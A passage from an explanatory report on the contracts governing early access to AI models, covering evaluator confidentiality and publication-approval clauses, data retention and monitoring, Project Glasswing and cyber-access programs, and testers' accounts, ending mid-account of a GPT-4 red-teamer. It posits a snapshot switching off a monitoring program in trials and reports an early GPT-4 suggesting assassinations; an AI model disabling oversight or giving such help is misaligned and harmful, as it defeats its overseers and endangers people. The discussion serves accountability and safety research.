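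**Logging.** OpenAI's business contracts, not its Early Access Terms, allow it to store prompts. The Business Terms refer to separate privacy commitments for the details of storage, and they require OpenAI to delete customer content within 30 days of the contract's end unless the law requires it to keep the content.

Anthropic's clearest power to keep records is its right to override zero data retention for Covered Models, even when customers use the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic ordinarily has no access to what those customers enter, so a bank that chose a cloud platform for that reason would need to check whether the model was covered. The clause does not lift the ban on training.

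The Early Access Terms expressly allow OpenAI to read customer content. Its business contracts allow it to use prompts and outputs to enforce its policies, which implies some review, and the Services Agreement also allows it to use them to prevent abuse. For Covered Models, Anthropic may perform "safety reviews". Neither company specifies in these documents whether a person or a program does the reviewing, or how many employees may see the material. Customers must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

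In a program for life scientists, OpenAI loosens a model's safeguards for selected institutions. They get more detailed answers about biology that could be used to help or harm people, and OpenAI continues to monitor them closely for abuse.

**Ending access.** The Early Access Terms give OpenAI its broadest power to end access, because its business contracts require a ground for suspension. Anthropic may suspend a customer over a security risk, a breach or a legal problem, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It must try to give written notice of a suspension. It may also end the whole contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Access to an unreleased model could end sooner, since Anthropic offers beta services only temporarily.

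A lab negotiating with a developer should decide which of the developer's powers worries it most. Zero data retention would help protect the 400 test questions, but it would not stop the developer from ending the test after question 250 if the results looked bad. To prevent that, the lab would need the developer to promise access until a fixed date. Outsiders might never hear about a dispute between the two, because both OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private.

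Of the four companies, Google takes the widest license over testers' prompts and outputs, and only Meta makes feedback compulsory.

| Terms | Feedback | Usage data | Monitoring | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Early Access Terms, with the Business Terms | Optional; OpenAI may use it without restriction | OpenAI may not use it to improve its services | OpenAI may review prompts and outputs to enforce its terms | OpenAI may withdraw access without notice or a reason |
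| Anthropic's commercial and service-specific terms | Optional; Anthropic may use it without obligation | Anthropic may not train on it unless the customer opts in | Anthropic may retain and review data from Covered Models | Anthropic may suspend on listed grounds, or end the contract on 30 days' notice; program terms may differ |
| Google's Gemini tester terms, with its general cloud terms | Optional; Google may use it without restriction | Google may use it to develop products after disguising it | Google may use raw prompts to check quality and diagnose faults | Google may suspend or discontinue a test product without notice |
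| Meta's terms for AI glasses | Required; Meta owns it | Meta collects logs and diagnostic data | Through the same logs | Meta may end access at any time without notice |

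## The contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025

On November 19, 2025, OpenAI published parts of its contracts with evaluators who test models before release. The three "illustrative excerpts", roughly 600 words in all, appear in an appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI did not disclose who had signed the contracts or when.

The publication clause sets out when an evaluator may use its results for research. The confidentiality clause lists what the evaluator must keep secret. The two-year clause, which seems to come from a different contract, puts a time limit on most of the confidentiality obligations and exempts some research from them.

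### When an evaluator may publish

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its work product for research, academic publication, and scientific or educational purposes, on three conditions:

1. The use is not commercial.
2. It does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has expressly permitted this in writing beforehand.
3. OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing before "any publication or disclosure".

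The evaluator must meet all three conditions, and the last gives OpenAI a right to approve the whole report. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer and does not limit its grounds for refusing. Under that wording, the evaluator cannot publish if OpenAI never answers. Many other contracts bar a company from "unreasonably" withholding approval or treat 30 days of silence as consent.

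"Disclosure" also covers much more than publication, so an evaluator who wanted an outside statistician to check a draft would apparently need approval first.

The ban on commercial use applies to what the evaluator does with its results, so accepting payment from OpenAI for the test does not by itself make a later paper commercial. It is less clear whether an evaluator that sells its services could show the paper to prospective customers.

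Under the clause, either the evaluator "retains" the right to use the results or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". OpenAI would only need to license back something it owned, so some of these contracts presumably give OpenAI ownership of the evaluator's scores and transcripts. In those cases, the evaluator could use them for research only as this clause allows.

### Which snapshots count as public

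Under the publication clause, confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition covers "versions and snapshots", so launching one snapshot of a model does not make the others public.

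A model's status is judged on the date the results are published, so a result can lose this protection without anyone deciding to lift it. If an evaluator tests a snapshot on March 20 and OpenAI launches it on March 29, the snapshot is no longer a Non-Public Model for a paper published on April 5.

A snapshot that OpenAI never launches stays non-public forever. The same is true of some versions made especially for testing, such as the "helpful-only" models that OpenAI gives certain evaluators. OpenAI trains these models to answer any request, however harmful, and is unlikely ever to offer them to the public. One of the most important things an evaluator can find out is how much such a model could help someone build a weapon, and this clause keeps the answer confidential indefinitely. The clause applies equally to reassuring overall results and dangerous transcripts.

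A model that OpenAI offers only to selected institutions, such as the version with loosened safeguards for life scientists, would probably count as non-public too.

An evaluator may also depend on OpenAI to learn which snapshot is the public one and whether a bug has affected its results, because an outsider can't work out either from the model's answers. METR received early snapshots of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on November 4 and 7, 2025. On November 11, it learned that it should consider the second one final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that snapshot's results and that it should ideally rerun its tests.

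METR's published report nevertheless includes some results from the early snapshot. METR gave the model two long programming projects, and three of the five attempts at each used that snapshot. All of them failed. OpenAI had to approve the report, so it evidently lets evaluators publish some results from snapshots it has not released.

### Why the contracts themselves stay secret

The confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, customers, technology or research that the evaluator receives or can access through the job. It also covers the evaluator's work product and the "terms and conditions" of the agreement. The evaluator must hold all of this in "strict confidence" and use it only to perform services for OpenAI.

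If this clause and the publication clause belong to the same contract, they conflict. The evaluator may publish its work product as long as it reveals no confidential information, but all of its work product is confidential information. Read literally, the contract bars the evaluator from publishing its results without OpenAI's written permission. A judge would surely try to give the publication clause some effect, but an evaluator without that permission could not safely assume that the model's launch left it free to publish.

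The protection for information about OpenAI's research has already affected at least one report. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments in which OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses, and recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for when a model counts as dangerous. METR's description of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft. OpenAI had METR remove the reference because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did not change its conclusions and was able to tell readers what kind of material it had removed. But changes between drafts of a safety paper could help readers see how a company handled criticism.

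Because the contract's terms are secret, an evaluator cannot post its contract online, give it to a reporter, or compare it with another evaluator's. An evaluator that asks for a 30-day limit on OpenAI's review has no good way of finding out whether OpenAI has already agreed to one with someone else, while OpenAI knows what is in all its contracts. At least in the published wording, only the evaluator promises secrecy, so OpenAI is free to publish whichever clauses it likes.

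*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, describes confidential, individually negotiated contracts as nearly universal in the field. Regulators and the public rarely see their terms on scope, access or publication rights.

The secrecy could prevent an evaluator from explaining why it has published nothing, so outsiders could not tell a blocked report from a test that never took place. If OpenAI refused to approve a report, the refusal would arguably be confidential because it is information about OpenAI that the evaluator learned through its work. The clause that allowed the refusal would also be confidential.

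The confidentiality clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, so evaluators may now discuss the wording that OpenAI released in its post. It is less certain whether an evaluator may confirm that its own contract contains that wording.

The clause also exempts information that the evaluator already had or properly received from someone else. It does not exempt information the evaluator develops independently, although OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers does. The published wording sets no end date for confidentiality.

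### The two-year clause

The two-year clause uses different terms from the other two. It refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and protects "Proprietary Information", whereas the others bind a "Supplier". Lawyers do not normally change terms within a contract. The two-year clause looks like part of a standard NDA to which OpenAI added a paragraph for researchers, and the other two look like parts of a services contract. An evaluator might sign either agreement or both.

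The clause lifts the duty of confidentiality from several kinds of information:

- **Old information.** The duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.
- **Published research.** Information in a noncommercial research or academic publication is exempt if OpenAI approved it in writing, *or* if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.
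- **Information from elsewhere.** The usual exemptions apply to what is already public, what the recipient already knew, what a third party rightfully disclosed, and what the recipient developed independently.

The "or" in the exemption for research makes this clause much looser than the publication clause. A researcher who tests the generally available version does not need OpenAI's approval to publish the results. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that information qualifies, so OpenAI would have a say over a paper's paragraphs about an unreleased snapshot but not over the rest.

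The exemption for independent development covers only work by people who have had no access to OpenAI's information. If all twelve employees of a small evaluator worked on the test, the evaluator would have no one on staff whose work qualified.

The recipient may also make disclosures that a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This matters to developers because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns, a court may be able to compel the disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them with an evaluator. The provision does not cover findings that an evaluator volunteers to a regulator.

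The two years run from the disclosure of each piece of information, not from the end of the contract. An evaluator that OpenAI briefed regularly would have a separate expiry date for each briefing, and would need good records to know what it could discuss.

The evaluator would also have to judge what was still a trade secret, and it bears the risk of getting this wrong. A training method could easily keep its commercial value for longer than two years, but a test score for a discarded snapshot probably would not, because a competitor could do little with it.

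### A worked example: publishing on April 5

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator begins testing snapshot A on March 1. On March 12, it finds that A switched off a monitoring program in 9 of 100 trials. OpenAI never releases A, but launches a later snapshot, B, on March 29. The evaluator reruns the trials on the public version as part of the same job, and B switches off the program in 2 of 100. The evaluator wants to publish both figures on April 5 in a free research paper.

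| Clause, taken alone | The figure for A on April 5 | The figure for B on April 5 | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication clause | Confidential; the evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission | No longer confidential as the result of a Non-Public Model, but the evaluator still needs written approval | No change, because OpenAI has still not released A |
| Confidentiality clause | Confidential as work product | Confidential as work product, although anyone can use B | No change, because the clause has no end date |
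| Two-year clause | Confidential unless OpenAI approves it in writing | The evaluator may publish without approval | The evaluator may publish the figure for A unless it is still a trade secret |

The rerun is therefore much more useful to an evaluator with the two-year clause. Under the other two clauses, the evaluator's best chance of publishing the figure for B without approval would be to finish the job, open an ordinary account and run the trials again at its own expense. It could then argue that the new results were not "Supplier Work Product". OpenAI did not publish the definition of that term, so it is hard to judge that argument. The argument might be weaker if the evaluator had designed the trials during the job.

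If the evaluator had tested snapshot B before launch, it could have skipped the rerun. Both the publication clause and the two-year clause depend on whether the public can use that version now, not on whether it could on the day of the test.

Without permission to mention A, the evaluator could publish only that B switched off the program in 2 of 100 trials. That would be accurate, but readers would not learn that A had done so in 9 of 100 trials a few weeks earlier. The secrecy would hide an improvement that OpenAI might be proud of, as well as the behavior of a model that OpenAI's own staff may have been using in the meantime.

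Even under the two-year clause, the evaluator could not publish the figure for A until March 12 two years later, if the period began when it obtained the result. By then, OpenAI would struggle to show that "9 of 100" still had commercial value. OpenAI's method for reducing the rate to 2 could well remain a trade secret, and the evaluator would have to leave it out. Newer models would probably have replaced both snapshots several times by that date, and the figure would mainly interest people studying the history of the technology.

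### OpenAI's reasons for reviewing reports

OpenAI says it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also says the NDA benefits evaluators by letting the company share non-public information they need for their work.

Developers have strong reason to check reports for confidential information, because an evaluator may not know which technical details would help a competitor and cannot take back a published report. METR, which has more experience of these reviews than most, considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check for accidental leaks.

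Letting OpenAI check a report's accuracy can help too. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI knew about a bug that METR could not have discovered, and a report based on the affected results could have been misleading. But OpenAI could correct such errors with a right to read and comment on a draft, without a veto. Accuracy is also a much more flexible ground for a veto than confidentiality, because people who disagree about what a result means often accuse each other of getting the facts wrong.

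The publication clause, as released, does not limit OpenAI to either reason, so the company could refuse a report because its conclusions were embarrassing. OpenAI may never have done so, but an evaluator who wanted to hold the company to those reasons would have to rely mainly on its public statements and any private agreements.

No one seems to have published criticism aimed specifically at the post, so there has been no reply from OpenAI. The closest to a criticism is a footnote in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out on the same day. In it, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property issues rather than approving METR's conclusions about risk. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions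 that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's freedom to publish results based on public access fits the two-year clause better than the publication clause, which requires approval in every case. METR may therefore have signed something like the two-year clause, although an informal promise from OpenAI would also explain this freedom.

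The footnote also describes a narrower review than OpenAI's post does, since it does not mention accuracy. The two organizations may have summarized the same arrangement differently. If they understood it differently, the written contract would probably decide the matter, and the published wording favors OpenAI.

METR (2026) reported that the same requirement for review and approval still applied when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI has since said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

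As evidence that evaluators can publish, OpenAI links to three reports it had reviewed: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. These show that OpenAI sometimes grants approval, but they can't be used to estimate how often it refuses, because a report it blocked could not appear on the list.

OpenAI also summarizes evaluators' findings in its own system cards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the company said it does this "where possible and relevant". An evaluator whose report OpenAI had blocked therefore could not be sure the system card would include the findings.

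### Pay

OpenAI also states in the post that it offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. It says it offers payment because the field needs stable funding.

The credits OpenAI offers alongside or instead of cash can be worth a lot. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's models, their AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 in credits, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An evaluator that refuses cash on principle may still find it hard to refuse credits, since few nonprofits could afford to run large tests without them.

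OpenAI's promise rules out paying an evaluator more for a favorable report, but the evaluator still has an incentive to stay on good terms with its client. The standard warning comes from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting for it. Those fees gave the firm a reason to keep Enron happy, even without a bonus for clean accounts. An AI evaluator has an additional reason to keep OpenAI happy, because OpenAI also controls its access to the next model.

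None of the excerpts contains a payment clause. The contracts may well include the promise about results, but the only public evidence of it is OpenAI's general statement.

### What the excerpts leave out

The publication clause has an ellipsis immediately after its heading, marking omitted text. The two-year clause begins by providing that "the foregoing" does not apply to certain information, but OpenAI did not publish the preceding text, so readers can see the exceptions but not the rule they modify.

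OpenAI also left out several provisions that an evaluator would want to read before signing:

- how long OpenAI has to review a draft, and what happens if it misses the deadline;
- whether an evaluator can appeal a refusal or tell anyone about it;
- how long the evaluator keeps its access, and on what grounds OpenAI may end it;
- what the evaluator would owe for a breach;
- whether OpenAI may keep the evaluator's prompts or train on them.

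The last of these affects whether the evaluator can reuse its questions on later models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on an evaluator's data. METR did not have zero data retention for the versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that showed the model's reasoning, and METR's account does not specify what OpenAI could do with the prompts it kept.

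The word "illustrative" also leaves unclear whether the excerpts are OpenAI's usual terms, its most presentable ones, or examples of how much its contracts vary. The last is fairly plausible, because the publication clause and the two-year clause differ. If so, two evaluators could run the same test on the same public model, and only one would need OpenAI's permission to publish.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addressed some of the missing subjects for evaluators who work inside the company. It introduced protocols with separate parts on dispute resolution and on publication and disclosure periods.

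## What is known of commercial and government partners' contracts

The excerpts OpenAI released come from its contracts with evaluators. Much less is public about the contracts under which businesses and government bodies use a model before release. The best material concerns models that developers restrict to selected organizations because they are good at hacking. Even for these models, outsiders mostly have program rules and a few public arguments about those rules, not the signed agreements.

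A signed contract could become public in several ways. American public companies must file contracts that are material to their business, but they can usually omit contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and they may redact sensitive terms. Three weeks of free access to a model would hardly be material to a company the size of Microsoft. A lawsuit could also make a contract public, although the arbitration clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms make that less likely. A public body might have to release a contract under a freedom-of-information law, unless it could withhold it as confidential commercial information.

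### What partners announce

Partners can get experimental models and programming tools through OpenAI's organization page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI describes this access as "under MNDA", meaning a mutual nondisclosure agreement, in which both sides promise secrecy. The page shows no public code or members, so a visitor cannot tell which companies belong.

A mutual NDA is better for a partner than the confidentiality clause OpenAI published for evaluators, in which only the evaluator agrees to keep information confidential. For example, a bank that describes a planned product to OpenAI's engineers during a test needs OpenAI to keep the plan confidential. But a mutual NDA can still define OpenAI's confidential information much more broadly than the partner's.

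On November 11, 2026, Parloa, the customer-service company that had tried GPT-5.1 Thinking before the model's launch, announced that it had joined OpenAI's program for testing unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *Parloa Joins OpenAI's Early Model Testing Program as Deal Expands*, engineers from the two companies expect to meet in person several times to work on response speed, reliability and operating costs. The companies also expect OpenAI's marketplace to offer Parloa's platform. Parloa did not disclose which models it would test, the schedule, or the commercial terms of the marketplace listing.

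Parloa and OpenAI expect experience from customer interactions to guide the engineering work. Parloa's engineers might describe common problems to OpenAI's engineers, or Parloa might share call transcripts. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the descriptions would count as feedback, but OpenAI would need Parloa's consent to use transcripts entered as prompts to improve its services.

Parloa's announcement shows that it has access and roughly when that access began. It also suggests that OpenAI approved the publicity, since an OpenAI executive supplied a quotation. The absence of a clause from the announcement, such as a duty to send OpenAI weekly reports on every model Parloa tests, is poor evidence that the contract lacks it. Few potential customers care about terms such as who owns a bug report, and the contract may forbid Parloa to discuss them.

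Partners may be bound by restrictions that a public announcement doesn't mention. Anthropic's launch announcement for Project Glasswing mentioned no restriction on what partners could tell others, but six weeks later Anthropic publicly loosened such a restriction.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program.

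Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so participants. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The arrangement resembles a subsidized trial more than a job, since Anthropic covered the cost of using the model but announced no payment for the partners' time.

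In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each first had to meet the company's security requirements, but does not list those requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it applied its security requirements.

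The launch announcement for Project Glasswing committed Anthropic, not the partners, to reporting publicly within 90 days. It said partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave early results after 45 days, including detailed figures from partners. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of high or critical severity. Partners were clearly telling Anthropic a good deal, but it is unclear whether their contracts required them to.

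Anthropic held back most of the details for a separate reason. The software industry, by convention, waits 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to update their software.

### The argument over partners' secrecy

In May 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the program's participants had to sign an NDA that stopped them from telling other organizations about critical vulnerabilities. In the letter, which his office reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that rely on similar software.

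Anthropic disputed part of this. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA". The spokesperson added that partners had asked for confidentiality protections at the start and that the agreements they signed included them. A confidentiality clause in a larger agreement binds a partner as much as a separate NDA does, so Anthropic's answer does not contradict Gottheimer's main point.

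Partners may well have wanted some secrecy, since no bank would want Anthropic to reveal 300 serious holes in the bank's systems. But a clause that protects a partner's secrets normally leaves that partner free to disclose them. Anthropic had to adapt the agreements to let partners share more of their own findings, so the protections probably went beyond partners' secrets. They may have covered Anthropic's information about what the model could do, or stopped one partner from revealing another's flaws.

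Gottheimer wrote that the NDA prevented "any information sharing with other organizations" about the vulnerabilities, but this description was probably too broad. Partners were scanning open-source software that other people maintain, and they could hardly get its flaws fixed without telling the maintainers. Anthropic also wrote in June that members had shared information with each other and worked with third parties within the first weeks.

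In May, Anthropic began telling partners they could share findings, tools and code at their discretion, and could generally disclose that they were in the program. These details come from teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, a copy of a Reuters story. The permission to disclose involvement suggests that at least some partners' access had been confidential.

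Gottheimer took the change as a response to his letter. Lydia Zhang, president of the security company Ridge Security Technology, told Security Boulevard that pressure from OpenAI's rival program, Daybreak, was a more believable explanation. Zhang also objected that no law or industry convention defines how a partner should use its "discretion". A partner that warns too many people about an unpatched flaw could help attackers, and the revised terms, as described publicly, let the partner decide how many is too many.

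### Retention, monitoring and removal

It is unclear how long Anthropic kept partners' data from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's published retention rule for Covered Models took effect on June 9, 2026. *Covered Models* lists models from that date, starting with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and does not include Mythos Preview. Any retention terms for the preview were presumably in the partners' own agreements.

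For the later models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, and automated systems search them for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot read them by default. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each viewing is recorded in a log they cannot alter. After the 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These rules are much more specific than Anthropic's general right to perform "safety reviews".

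Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards, and each might look harmless alone.

On October 6, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards on its models for approved security work. The program's rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are therefore now the best public guide to the conditions on Glasswing members.

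The top tier is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. New applicants must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use, and use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government". The tier allows up to 25 users, which would be a low limit for Microsoft or Google, so the largest Glasswing members may well have negotiated different terms.

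Participants must accept data retention unless they have an exemption. By default, they must also accept human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may also remove a participant that uses the program to serve customers without separate approval.

Fintable, a participant in an earlier version of the program, posted its approval email from Anthropic in September 2026. The email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the looser safeguards to the uses Fintable had described in its application, subject to "ongoing monitoring". Anthropic reserved the right to revoke or narrow this access if Fintable strayed outside those uses. A company that applied to test its website and later began testing its suppliers' software could therefore lose access even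 if the suppliers had agreed.

### OpenAI's matching terms

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified businesses and security professionals use its most capable models for work that could help either attackers or defenders. Approval is not automatic, and one factor is how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

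OpenAI publishes the participant terms in English on the Albanian-language version of its application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. Customers must tell OpenAI if the information in their application changes and must immediately report any suspected misuse of their logins. Additional rules for government users forbid contractors from using the government version for their own corporate security or product development.

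| Condition | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Use on behalf of customers | Requires separate approval | A customer needs written consent to share or sell the capabilities |
| Data retention | Required unless the participant has an exemption | The participant terms do not cover it |
| Removal | At Anthropic's sole discretion, if it sees a policy violation | At OpenAI's sole discretion, to protect its services or business, without a refund |

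OpenAI's liability terms are unusually harsh. If someone uses a customer's logins in a way that breaks the program's terms and a third party sues over it, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the normal limits on the customer's liability do not apply. For example, if an employee used the model to hack into a hospital's systems, the employer could owe OpenAI the full cost of the hospital's lawsuit. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to cover such costs.

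Gottheimer had also urged OpenAI to let participants in this program share what they find. The participant terms contain no confidentiality clause, but participants may still be bound by one, because the terms form part of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which has such a clause, or of a private enterprise agreement if the customer has signed one. Under the Services Agreement, participants could presumably disclose a flaw in their own software, since that is their own information, but they might not be free to describe how an unreleased model found it.

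### What large customers demanded on retention

Anthropic's 30-day rule was difficult for businesses that had zero data retention, particularly banks and other regulated companies. Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative. The alternative applies to models already released, but it is still useful evidence of what large companies ask for. At least one of the customers it quotes, the financial technology company FIS, is also in Project Glasswing.

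Under the new system, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyze the data, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. More than 100 customers helped develop the system, as did a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Many customers explained that strict rules govern who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, so their own employees had to review any warnings.

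These customers gained control over storage and human review, but Anthropic did not stop monitoring. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. While preparing the new system, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, though it may withdraw that arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

Some companies also limited their use of the models. On September 14, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) relayed a report that companies had become worried about their intellectual property, and that zero data retention and servers cut off from outside networks had become vital to some large users. Nvidia was also a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so a company can evidently want early access to a model and still be wary of what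 it enters into it.

The report covers companies' own restrictions and does not describe what Nvidia's or Palantir's contracts allow a developer to keep. But when a big customer uses a model less, the developer has a commercial reason to change its terms. A small tester such as Lindmoor Desk can also withhold sensitive data from a model, but a developer is unlikely to redesign its storage system to win Lindmoor back.

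### Government testers

CAISI, the American testing body, has disclosed few terms of its memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda are often not binding, so CAISI might have no legal remedy if a developer delivered a model late or withdrew it during a test.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic could therefore cite the result, but it did not say in its post whether it could review the findings first or whether the institute could keep the transcripts.

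In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program for developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order did not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

In August, the administration previewed its unpublished framework for these reviews to selected technology companies. It generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A small developer cannot easily prepare for a review, or decide whether to volunteer for one, without knowing what the government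 will ask for.

### The White House and its trusted partners

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be true, because the government could choose a model's early users without approving its release.

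Companies in the White House's "trusted partner" program get the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and that people outside the administration are confused about the program. A company that doesn't know how the government picks members can't tell what might get it removed. Its contract probably wouldn't help much, since it is presumably with the developer, who may be able to suspend access anyway.

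The government can also end access for everyone. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which essentially forced them offline. The government gave no official explanation at the time, and a bipartisan group of House members demanded one. Anthropic later restored both models, but approved partners had lost access to Mythos 5 within days of its launch without breaking any rule. A partner planning a long security test would therefore want its contract to specify whether it keeps unused credits and can still retrieve its results if the government shuts off the model.

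## Testers' accounts of secrecy, unpaid work and lost access

Individual testers sometimes describe terms that companies and government bodies do not publish. Most public accounts concern OpenAI. They include events that a contract cannot record, such as what happened after a tester talked to outsiders. But testers usually paraphrase their agreements, so the exact wording is rarely available.

### A program that testers could not mention

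Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave some outside researchers access under an NDA that barred them from revealing that the program existed. Rachel Freedman, a participating AI safety researcher, described the program in comments on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site. She thought only 5 to 10 researchers took part. They could send requests to particular versions of the model but had far less access than employees did.

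OpenAI did not advertise the program. Freedman had the impression that the company wanted to keep GPT-4 itself secret. OpenAI later released the researchers from the NDA. When someone asked Freedman for a source, she replied that she had no proof beyond her word.

There is little reason to doubt Freedman. She mentioned the program while discussing what access outsiders get, not to complain, and she corrected people who thought the access was more generous than it was. Still, her difficulty shows how well this kind of NDA works. While it was in force, nobody outside the program could ask how many safety researchers had tried GPT-4 or whether OpenAI had acted on their advice, because they didn't know there were testers to ask. Freedman has described the program but not what she found in the model, and it is unclear whether the release covers her findings.

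OpenAI was more open about its Red Teaming Network and advertised publicly for members (OpenAI, 2023). The work is paid and could take as little as five hours a year. Projects may stay secret indefinitely, but membership does not restrict people from publishing their other research.

The boundary between a project and a member's other research could be unclear. For example, a chemist on a confidential project might learn that a model reveals dangerous steps when asked to correct a deliberately wrong recipe. If she later tried the same method on a public model and published the result, she would be using only public access, but the idea would have come from the project. OpenAI's FAQ does not address such cases.

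According to the FAQ, OpenAI has published many red-teaming findings in its system cards and blog posts. The public may therefore learn what the chemist found, but OpenAI would write the account and judge how much the finding matters. Membership also does not guarantee work, because OpenAI chooses people for each project. A member who had annoyed the company might never hear from it again and would have no way of knowing why.

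### Nathan Labenz's removal from the GPT-4 red team

The most detailed account of a tester losing access is *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in which Nathan Labenz described how OpenAI dropped him from its GPT-4 red team in 2022. Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, first received the model that August through a customer preview. He was astonished by it, asked to join a safety review, and spent the next two months testing the model about 80 hours a week.

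By his count, the red team had about 30 participants, and only half were engaged. OpenAI gave them little direction and no information about its launch plans. The first version he tested would help with almost anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but the model still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

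Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have it under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the launch. When the staff would not tell him, he decided that more senior people ought to know.

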